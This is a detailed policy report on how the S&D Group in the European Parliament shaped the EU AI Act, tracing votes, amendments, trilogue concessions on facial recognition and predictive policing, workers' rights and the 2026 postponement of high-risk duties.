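# The S&D Group in the European Parliament and the making of the EU AI Act

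## The S&D Group and how it came to lead on the AI Act

The Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D) is the centre-left political group in the European Parliament, and the second largest after the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). From 2021 to 2024 one of its members, Brando Benifei of Italy, led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. For most of that time he led it jointly with Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe. The S&D Group wanted a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, protection for workers whose employers use AI, and binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It got part of what it wanted, but almost every group supported the law, so it takes some care to identify what S&D itself contributed.

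### How Parliament makes a law

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit by political family, not by country. German Social Democrats, Spanish Socialists and the Italian Democratic Party all belong to S&D. A group agrees a common line and urges its members to follow it, though it cannot force them to. In each committee, the groups' coordinators hand out reports, and each one a group takes uses up some of its allotted points. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of the internal market committee's minutes, records in an English annex that in January 2022 S&D took an opinion on gas and hydrogen markets for one point and the EPP took one on transport networks for half a point.

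The MEP who takes on a law is its rapporteur, and when two committees share the lead there are two co-rapporteurs. Rapporteurs write the first draft, propose compromises and speak for Parliament in negotiations, but they cannot adopt any of the text alone. Every other group appoints a shadow rapporteur to follow the file, any group can table amendments, and the committee and then the full Parliament (the plenary) vote. The post lasts for only one file. When the AI omnibus, the 2026 law amending the AI Act, came to Parliament, Renew and the EPP supplied the rapporteurs and S&D's Kristian Vigenin was a shadow rapporteur, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

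A law like the AI Act starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, then have to agree on one text. Parliament's committees amend the proposal, and the full Parliament votes on the result, which becomes its negotiators' mandate. The negotiators take it into trilogues, closed meetings between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Any deal they reach goes back to Parliament and the Council for a final vote.

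### What the AI Act contains

The Act sets duties according to how dangerous a use of AI is. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help the police assess evidence, only under certain conditions. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage risks, check data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses the system, also has duties. Some other systems carry only a transparency duty. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks. Their providers must document them, and the providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce wider risks. Most other AI falls outside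 these duties.

### The 2020 ethics report

S&D members were working on AI rules before the Commission proposed any. Parliament cannot propose laws, but under Article 225 of the EU's treaty it can ask the Commission to do so. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish S&D member, drafted such a request, Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). MEPs adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, Silicon Republic reported.

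García del Blanco argued that ethical guidance alone could not guarantee that developers and users of AI would act fairly. The text therefore called for a regulation, which binds everyone in the EU directly. An annex would list high-risk sectors and uses, and the Commission could update it. High-risk technology would need a mandatory compliance assessment, and each member state would appoint a supervisory authority to carry it out. People would have a right to redress. Authorities using AI where fundamental liberties were at stake would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Developers of lower-risk technology could apply for a European certificate of ethical compliance.

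Much of this is recognisable in the AI Act, including the annex of high-risk uses, the power to update it, the check before a system reaches the market, the national authorities and the rights assessment. The Act does not include the ethics certificate, and it leaves most providers to assess their own high-risk systems, whereas García del Blanco had wanted a public authority to do it.

The resemblance is weaker evidence of S&D influence than it looks. The Commission did cite the 2020 resolution in a recital (an introductory paragraph) of its proposal, and the co-rapporteurs' draft report reproduces that recital (European Parliament, 2022). But the Commission had published a white paper on AI in February 2020, eight months before Parliament voted. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* links that paper to the idea of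 a test before an AI product goes on sale. The right to redress is better evidence of Parliament's influence. MEPs asked for it in 2020, the co-rapporteurs added a chapter on remedies to the Commission's text in 2022, and the final law lets people complain and, for some decisions, demand an explanation.

On the same day in 2020, MEPs also adopted reports from other groups, one on liability by Axel Voss of the EPP and one on intellectual property by Stéphane Séjourné of Renew. In *S&Ds*, a press statement issued around the vote, the S&D Group claimed "a leading role", which is fair for the ethics text. That text was cautious on facial recognition, accepting its use by public authorities if the use was disclosed, targeted and limited in time. Agence Europe recorded that MEPs rejected an amendment from the left-wing GUE/NGL group for a moratorium in public spaces. Two years later, after their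 colleague Petar Vitanov had drafted a 2021 report on AI in policing, S&D members asked for far stricter limits.

### The special committee on AI

Parliament also set up a temporary Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which began work in September 2020. Its task was to study AI's effect on the economy and compare other countries' approaches, not to amend a law. S&D did not lead the committee, which Tudorache chaired. The European Parliament (2022) minutes list Voss as rapporteur, and García del Blanco was the S&D spokesperson.

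The plenary adopted AIDA's recommendations on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Going by the summary that IEU Monitoring (2022) republished, the tone was closer to the EPP's than to S&D's, with MEPs wanting public debate to focus on AI's potential to complement human labour and warning that the EU had fallen behind in the race for tech leadership. S&D supported the report anyway and set out its own priorities. In the S&D Group's *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans, not just be a tool*, García del Blanco opposed AI surveillance at work, and Benifei said the group would keep fighting both such surveillance and biometric recognition in public spaces. AIDA gave the group a platform and probably some expertise, but not control of the text.

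### How Benifei got the file

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and in June Parliament referred it to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Benifei became the committee's rapporteur. An early Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists Benifei as the only rapporteur, with shadow rapporteurs from five other groups, but lists the committee's lead role as provisional.

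Other committees also wanted responsibility for the law. According to the minutes of January 2022, the civil liberties committee asked for a joint procedure, in which two committees write and vote on one report together. The legal affairs and industry committees both challenged the internal market committee for the lead, and the culture committee asked to be associated. Negotiations failed, and on 8 October 2021 the conference of committee chairs recommended a joint procedure with legal affairs, leaving civil liberties a smaller role.

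On 1 December 2021, after a dispute that had lasted seven months according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), the leaders of the political groups split the lead between the internal market and civil liberties committees. The legal affairs, industry and culture committees kept a say over particular parts. Benifei stayed on for the internal market committee, and Tudorache became co-rapporteur for civil liberties.

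So S&D now shared a post it had held alone, with a liberal as its partner. The arrangement also gave a central role to the committee that deals with policing and privacy, which probably helped members of both groups who wanted tighter limits on surveillance. The two men described the task a little differently before their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Benifei talked about protecting citizens and consumers while helping small firms, and Tudorache about balancing fundamental rights against Europe's competitiveness.

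### The draft report of April 2022

The co-rapporteurs published their draft on 20 April 2022. They were frank about its limits: it held the points on which they "could easily agree". Those were not trivial. They proposed to:

- ban predictive policing of individuals, as a breach of the presumption of innocence
- add high-risk uses, including systems that influence voters, sort patients for treatment or decide who can get health and life insurance
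- make public authorities register the high-risk systems they use, and make users tell people when such a system helps decide about them
- let the Commission step in where an infringement affected three or more member states.

The co-rapporteurs also made a concession to industry by turning the Commission's requirement that datasets be free of errors into an aim to pursue as far as possible. They refused to exempt any type of AI in advance, including general-purpose AI.

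The draft left out the hardest question, biometric recognition. *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, a note from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, listed it among the unresolved issues, along with regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes for companies). In *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, the digital rights network EDRi criticised the draft for leaving out bans on remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and predictive policing aimed at places.

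S&D members quickly moved to fill these gaps. When the two committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, several announced amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, and Benifei promised to ask for an impact assessment that took account of vulnerable groups. Voss and the EPP's shadow rapporteur, Deirdre Clune, urged caution about burdens and definitions, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) reported that MEPs in the lead committees had tabled more than 3,300 amendments by June.

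### The votes of 2023 and 2024

It took nearly a year to turn the amendments into one text. On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted it by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). (Parliament's press release gave 84 in favour.) All 23 S&D members who voted were in favour, as were 26 of the 29 from the EPP.

The plenary then adopted Parliament's negotiating mandate on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Before that vote, MEPs rejected EPP amendments that would have let the police use live biometric identification in exceptional cases, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*. Straight after the vote, Tudorache asked the plenary to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the Council, and the first trilogue began that evening.

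More trilogues followed in July, September and October. In November, a dispute over foundation models, the large models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, nearly stopped the talks. The negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8–9 December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

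HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* breaks the March 2024 vote down by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
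| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-attached members | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

### Whose text was it?

S&D was the most united of the large groups, but the table is weak evidence of who shaped the law, because MEPs voted on the whole deal as a single amendment and could not reject only the parts they disliked. The seat counts matter more: S&D held 140 of 705 seats. With the Greens and The Left it had 249, well short of a majority, so it needed Renew or votes from further right to pass anything the EPP opposed.

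A position of Parliament therefore does not prove the influence of one group. The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, published on the day of the June 2023 vote, lists the ban on predictive policing among the priorities the group had "managed to anchor" in the text. But Benifei and Tudorache had agreed on that ban easily in 2022, and Tudorache had publicly urged colleagues to support it. Renew's shadow rapporteur, Svenja Hahn, called the committee text a "liberal win", according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. Benifei used the words "compromise text" when he presented the text to the plenary.

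Amendments are more useful than press releases because they show what members asked for, and when. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) infers MEPs' positions from speeches and a dataset of 104,996 amendments from the 2014–2019 Parliament. But groups merge rival amendments into compromises before the committee votes, which makes it hard to trace a sentence back to whoever first proposed it. In the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) for the AI Act, for example, one compromise covers all of Articles 1 and 2 and a series of recitals.

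Roll-call votes on individual amendments help most where the groups split, as they did over biometric identification. They show who was on which side, and whether S&D could have won without the liberals. Accounts from rivals, who have little reason to flatter the group, and from the specialist press can fill in some of the rest. After the committee vote, for instance, Agence Europe reported that fundamental rights had been included in the test for high-risk systems at S&D's request, although the Commission's proposal had already named protecting those rights as an aim.

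None of these records covers the trilogues, where Parliament gave up parts of its mandate to keep others. The best available way to check that stage is to compare the Commission's proposal, the June 2023 mandate and the final law clause by clause.

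## Facial recognition, predictive policing and border control

Police use of AI caused the most open split in Parliament over the AI Act, and it was still unresolved on the last day of the December 2023 trilogue. Most of the argument concerned remote biometric identification, in which a computer compares the faces of people at a distance with the faces in a database. The people scanned don't have to stop or show a document, and they may not notice. The police can run the comparison live on a camera feed ("real-time" identification) or later on recorded footage ("retrospective" or "post" identification). The S&D Group wanted to ban real-time identification outright and most retrospective identification. The EPP and most governments wanted to let the police use both in serious cases.

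### The arguments

A live facial recognition system searching for one person in a crowd has to scan everyone who passes the camera, including people not suspected of anything. S&D members called this mass surveillance. Birgit Sippel, the group's coordinator on the civil liberties committee, said that even error-free systems would be unacceptable, according to *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who sat with the Greens.

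S&D members also argued that the tools discriminate and do not work well. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023), Benifei said that the cameras had proven risks of abuse and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white, but no proven benefit for public safety. His colleague Petar Vitanov said that criminals would always find a way to hide and the innocent would suffer. He cited a Pentagon system that failed to detect any of eight soldiers, some of whom somersaulted or used cardboard boxes. That system was meant to detect people, not match faces, so it is poor evidence about facial recognition. Arguments based on error also weaken as the technology improves, whereas Sippel's objection does not depend on accuracy.

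Jeroen Lenaers made the EPP's case in the same debate. He said every second counts when a child goes missing, because 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. The EPP therefore asked for exceptions to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals, much as the Commission had proposed. This is a strong argument against a total ban, which would stop police from using a missing child's photograph to search a live camera feed. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but he offered no evidence of how often live facial recognition would find a child in time.

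Digital rights groups wanted a ban without exceptions. In *EU*, its response to the December 2023 deal, Amnesty International cited its research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories to argue that no safeguards could prevent the harm. Some on the right also supported a ban. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, told the plenary that exceptions always expand, from searches for terrorists and missing children to searches for other suspects.

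### From Vitanov's resolution to Parliament's mandate

In October 2021 Parliament voted 377 to 248 to adopt a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law, drafted by Vitanov. According to JURIST's *European Parliament adopts resolution to ban biometric identification and mass surveillance* (2021), the resolution called for a total ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces and noted that the technology fails to identify ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, women and older people accurately. It also raised concerns about predictive policing and private face databases, such as the one run by the US company Clearview AI.

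In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, Vitanov himself called for something less absolute, a moratorium on police facial recognition for as long as the technology proved ineffective or discriminatory. He also accused the EPP and the far right of trying to create loopholes. According to Patrick Breyer, Benifei had signed an appeal against the amendments to the report on the eve of the vote.

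Renew's position mattered more, because S&D could hardly pass a ban without it. Early in 2022 Tudorache opposed a ban and thought the police had legitimate uses for facial recognition. By September he had changed his mind. "The mood has changed," he told Politico, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Renew had concluded that exemptions for the police would be very hard to control. With Renew's support, the groups in favour of a ban came within two seats of a majority, based on the seat counts of March 2024, so a few absences or votes from the right would be enough to pass it.

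On 8 November 2022, ten MEPs from S&D, the Greens, Renew and The Left held a meeting in Parliament with Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations. The programme, Greens/EFA's *Biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2022), lists Benifei, Sippel and Vitanov as S&D's co-hosts. Silicon Republic's *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance* (2022) reports that Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave examples of existing harm, including football fans who were fined after systems wrongly identified them.

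According to Breyer, the meeting ended with several commitments to refuse any trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Benifei was more careful in his recorded statement. He wanted a ban covering public and private spaces and both live and retrospective use, and promised to do his best to get a complete one "in the Parliament", but he did not promise to vote against a final law without such a ban.

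The Council was moving in the opposite direction. Governments settled their position that November, exempting military, defence and national security systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act biometrics use* reported that the common position ministers agreed on 6 December allowed the police to use remote identification in public when strictly necessary.

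The EPP tried to restore police exceptions in committee in May 2023, failed, and tried again with narrower amendments in plenary. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported that an agreement between the groups not to table new amendments had broken down. Vitanov said the EPP's changes would make the bans meaningless, and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens urged the EPP to respect the compromise. MEPs rejected the amendments on 14 June and then adopted the mandate by a large majority.

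In a statement republished by EUbusiness (2023), EDRi called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". Campaigners had sought a ban without exceptions, but the mandate still let the police search recorded footage with a court's permission. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) also complained that the bans on dangerous surveillance did not protect migrants at the borders.

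### The last days of the trilogue

By September 2023, Benifei had named biometric surveillance and copyright as the two largest open issues, while France and other member states sought a national security exemption, according to Akin's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023). In November, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he said Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", which left room for some concessions.

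The final round began on 6 December. Negotiators provisionally settled the rules for foundation models after 22 hours, then spent Friday 8 December on prohibited practices and safeguards for police use of biometrics, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. That day campaigners published EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), accusing governments of pushing "extremist demands" and asking Parliament not to trade rights for a deal.

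In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published "Prohibitions – final deal", the text that the Council put forward during these talks. It would have let the police sort people by race or religion where those characteristics had a direct link to a specific crime or threat, and it would not have required court approval for searches of recorded footage.

S&D appears to have been divided over the governments' demands. Citing Euractiv's reporting, Henning wrote that Tudorache and S&D's president, Iratxe García Pérez, seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least temporarily, while Benifei opposed them. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted a deal. In the end, Parliament's negotiators agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

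### What changed between the mandate and the law

The table compares the European Parliament's mandate, printed in its *Texts adopted* (2023), with the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, as adopted and published by the Council of the EU. "TFEU" refers to one of the EU's two main treaties.

| Practice | Mandate, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban on all use, by the police or anyone else (Art. 5(1)(d)) | Ban on police use, with three exceptions that need authorisation (Art. 5(1)(h) and 5(2)–(7)) |
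| Retrospective identification | Ban, unless a court approves in advance a targeted search over a serious past offence of a type in Art. 83(1) TFEU (Art. 5(1)(dd)) | High-risk use. Police searching for a suspect or convicted person need approval from a judge or administrative authority, requested within 48 hours at the latest, except for the first identification of a potential suspect (Art. 26(10)) |
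| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education (Art. 5(1)(dc)) | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Art. 5(1)(f)); high-risk elsewhere (Annex III, point 1(c)) |
| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences by individuals or groups from profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes (Art. 5(1)(da)) | Ban only on assessing an individual solely from profiling or personality traits (Art. 5(1)(d)); some other forms are high-risk (Annex III, point 6(d)) |
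| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, except for approved therapy with consent (Art. 5(1)(ba)) | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for police data (Art. 5(1)(g)) |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban (Art. 5(1)(db)) | Same ban (Art. 5(1)(e)) |
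| Migration and border uses | Ban on emotion recognition in border management (Art. 5(1)(dc)) | No ban specific to borders. Lie detectors, risk assessments, asylum tools and identification systems are high-risk (Annex III, point 7) |
| National security | No exemption among Parliament's amendments to Art. 2 | Exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Art. 2(3)) |

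Only the ban on scraping facial images remained unchanged in the final Act. The ban on live identification has three exceptions: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing terrorist attacks and specific, imminent threats to life; and locating or identifying suspects in 16 types of serious crime.

Parliament's resistance still changed the final law. The Council's December text would have banned predictive policing only where the police opened an investigation solely because of an AI prediction. The final ban applies earlier, to the risk assessment itself. The Council dropped its plan to allow sorting people by race or religion where there was a link to a crime, though the final text exempts the police's own categorising of biometric data. The Council also accepted a deadline of 24 hours instead of 48 for requesting urgent approval for live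 identification, and removed computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list of crimes.

Some late changes went against Parliament's wishes. The Council's text would have required a judge to approve live identification, but the final law also allows an independent administrative authority to approve it. The final wording on emotion recognition is almost exactly the Council's.

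### A murder suspect at a station

Under the mandate, police could not have used live facial recognition at a railway station to find a man they suspected of murder, and no judge could have authorised it. They might not have been able to use facial recognition on the station's recorded footage either. The mandate allowed that only for offences listed in Article 83(1) TFEU, such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime, and ordinary murder is not on that list.

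The final law allows the live search under these conditions:

- National law permits live identification for this purpose and this offence. In a country without such a law, the ban applies in full.
- The murder charge carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
- The police have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards.
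- A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, has approved the search as strictly necessary and limited its time, place and targets.

In urgent cases, the police can start using live facial recognition first and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based on a match alone.

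Searching the recorded footage is easier. If the police know whom they are looking for, they need approval, but can request it up to 48 hours after the search. If they have only an image of an unknown killer and want a name, they may need no approval under the Act, provided that the search is based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

### Borders and national security

Parliament was also partly responsible for the weak protection of migrants. Its mandate would have banned emotion recognition in border management, including AI "lie detectors" that read faces, but not most other migration tools. According to the document that Henning published, one entry in the high-risk list, on identifying people in migration and border control, came from a Parliament proposal. S&D members had wanted more protection. In 2022, Sippel asked for the Act to cover the EU's own large databases, such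 as those on visas and asylum seekers, which the Commission had initially left out. The final law covers AI in those systems but gives their operators until the end of 2030 to comply.

The national security exemption may matter more than any single ban. It applies whoever runs the system, so private contractors can benefit as well as intelligence services. Its main limit is that the system must be used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so the Act applies if the police also use it for ordinary investigations. The Council's December text had listed only military and defence purposes, while reserving governments' powers over national security. The final version explicitly adds national security purposes.

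### "Without making any concessions"

In the negotiations that followed its June 2023 mandate, Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification and the bans on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. It also accepted narrower bans on predictive policing and biometric categorisation, and weaker limits on searches of recorded footage. Benifei's statement in March 2024 that the group had defended rights "without making any concessions" is therefore wrong when measured against the mandate.

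The claim is easier to defend when the final law is compared with the Commission's original proposal. The proposal did not ban predictive policing, scraping, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition. It allowed live identification for crimes carrying a maximum sentence of at least three years, which the final law raised to four. In urgent cases, it let the police seek approval during or after the search, with no fixed deadline. The negotiators could fairly say that they had improved on it. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quoted Benifei as saying after the deal that the effort "was worth it". AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, credited Parliament with "key safeguards" but said governments had left people unprotected where they needed it most.

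Amnesty was harsher, saying that the three EU institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the Reclaim Your Face coalition objected that the law would, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for using such systems instead of ruling them out. It also pointed out that the Act's limits on live and retrospective identification did not bind private companies or administrative authorities. General data protection law still restricts what those bodies may do with biometric data.

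The coalition's most damaging charge was that governments, led by France, had used the "technical" talks after the deal to remove the rule limiting retrospective searches to serious cross-border crimes. The texts support this. Biometric Update's report of the December agreement describes searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, while Article 26(10) refers to any criminal offence. Parliament's negotiators conceded the change after the all-night bargaining was over.

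### The bans in force

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's rules on fines took effect six months later, but the lawmakers wanted the bans to affect other proceedings, such as civil cases, sooner. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each system needs its own assessment.

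National governments can permit all, some or none of the three exceptions for live identification, and can pass stricter laws. National authorities must report each year how many requests judges and other authorities decided and with what result, and the Commission must publish the combined figures. Those reports should eventually show whether the exceptions stay as narrow as the EPP promised.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) also added "nudifier" apps to the list of bans. But it postponed the duties on users of high-risk systems, including the requirement to get approval for searches of recorded footage. In late 2026 the police are therefore not yet bound by that requirement, though data protection law and national rules still apply.

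## Workers' rights, impact assessments and the 2026 postponement

The AI Act also puts duties on the employers, banks and public authorities that use high-risk systems. The S&D Group counts two of these duties as its own work. Some users must assess how a system may affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and employers must tell their workers before using such a system on them. The trilogue weakened both duties compared with Parliament's June 2023 mandate. Neither applies yet, because the AI omnibus, which most S&D members voted for, postponed them to December 2027.

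### Impact assessments

A provider can test whether a tool for spotting benefit fraud is accurate, but may not know which city will use it, which residents it will check, or what will happen to the people it flags. The deployer must answer those questions in writing, in a fundamental rights impact assessment, before first using the tool.

After the December 2023 deal, the S&D Group claimed "a crucial role" in introducing the impact assessments (*S&Ds lead the way to world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law credited two years of campaigning by its own coalition (*EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Both may be right. García del Blanco's 2020 report supports the group's claim, since it asked for a similar check by public authorities.

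The table compares the mandate (Articles 29 and 29a) with the final law (Articles 26 and 27).

| Question | Mandate, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | All deployers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, with the same exception |
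| What must the assessment contain? | Purpose, place and period of use; people affected; compliance with rights law; effects on rights, vulnerable groups and the environment; a detailed plan to reduce harm | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; people affected; specific risks; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including complaints |
| What if the deployer has no plan to reduce the risks? | It must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
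| Who has a say? | Representatives of affected groups, with six weeks to respond (optional for small and medium-sized firms) | No duty to consult anyone |
| Who sees the result? | The public sees a summary from public authorities and the largest platforms | The market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary from public authorities, but not from police or migration authorities |
| What must employers do before using a system at work? | Consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" and inform affected employees | Inform workers' representatives and affected workers |

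The biggest loss was over which companies must carry out an impact assessment. The S&D Group's December statement said that "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to do so. That is true of banks, insurers and firms that run public services, but not of most companies. ECNL's account of the deal, published the same month, said more accurately that the duty covered all public deployers and only some private ones.

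ECNL also worried that the law would not specify what an assessment must contain, and that the police would not have to publish theirs. The final text does specify the contents, but it does not require the police to publish their assessments. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends largely on national law.

### From consulting unions to informing workers

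On the day of the June 2023 vote, Benifei said Parliament had managed to include "the mandatory consultation of trade unions", according to the S&D Group. Consultation with a view to agreement obliges the employer to negotiate, though it doesn't give the union a veto. Under the final wording, reproduced by SpringLex, employers need only "inform workers’ representatives and the affected workers". The group's December statement listed the duty to inform among its successes and did not mention that the duty to consult had been dropped.

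The practical loss is smaller than the change of wording suggests. A 2002 directive already requires many employers to consult, with a view to agreement, on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. It covers firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. The Act leaves those rights intact, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* shows, and Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers better. The mandate would have added certainty, because an employer could not have argued that a new AI system was too minor a change to discuss.

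### A private firm buys hiring software

Suppose a private retailer with 200 employees buys software that ranks job applicants. The Act treats this as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, the retailer will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the system
- make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents
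- tell applicants that it uses the system to help decide about them
- explain the system's role, on request, to an applicant whom the decision significantly harms.

The firm will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is private and does not provide a public service. Data protection law will probably require a separate assessment of how it handles applicants' data.

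If the retailer also uses the software to choose staff for promotion, it clearly has to inform them and their representatives first. If the software ranks only outside applicants, the duty to inform workers may not apply, because it is doubtful whether any current worker is "affected", but the retailer must still tell the applicants. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, by contrast, already applies.

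### A separate law for AI at work

In December 2023, Benifei acknowledged that the AI Act could not fully deal with AI's effects on work and employment, and called for "a specific EU legislation on AI at the workplace".

The EU was already preparing such a law for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian S&D member, led Parliament's work on this law, the Platform Work Directive, which was adopted in 2024. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of these workers in the EU at about 43 million.

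The directive makes it easier for these workers to claim employee status, and limits how platforms may use software to monitor them or make decisions about them. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. It must tell workers what its systems monitor and decide. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand reasons and a review. The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Most of the rules on automated systems also protect the self-employed.

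Apart from the information duties, this goes well beyond what the AI Act gives workers. But a directive generally binds a private company only once a member state has written it into national law, and all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for doing so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

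About half of the 24 states that Simet and Bacciarelli counted as late were debating bills. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that in Germany, the chamber representing the state governments had to ask the federal government to present one. That chamber also suggested making delivery platforms employ their riders directly, since many now work through subcontractors. Stawiska reported that unions also worried that some governments would use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

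The law Benifei wanted does not exist for workers outside platform work. In December 2025, Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* mentions only guidance. In the few countries that have transposed the directive, a courier can therefore have stronger rights against a platform than a warehouse worker has against an employer using similar software.

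### The case for delay

The rules for listed high-risk uses, including the duties on employers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, after the Commission's draft plans to change the Act leaked, S&D wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Stieffatre reports in *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission’s desire* that the group rejected any reopening, modification or simplification of the Act before it took effect. The group called lowering the Act's protection "irresponsible" at a time when AI was causing serious problems.

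The Commission proposed the omnibus anyway, on 19 November. Its main argument was that the standards were not ready. These are technical specifications that show providers how to meet the Act's general requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, says that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member and one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, also argued for competitiveness, saying in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that Europe should make it easier to use AI and not punish companies for adding it to safe products.

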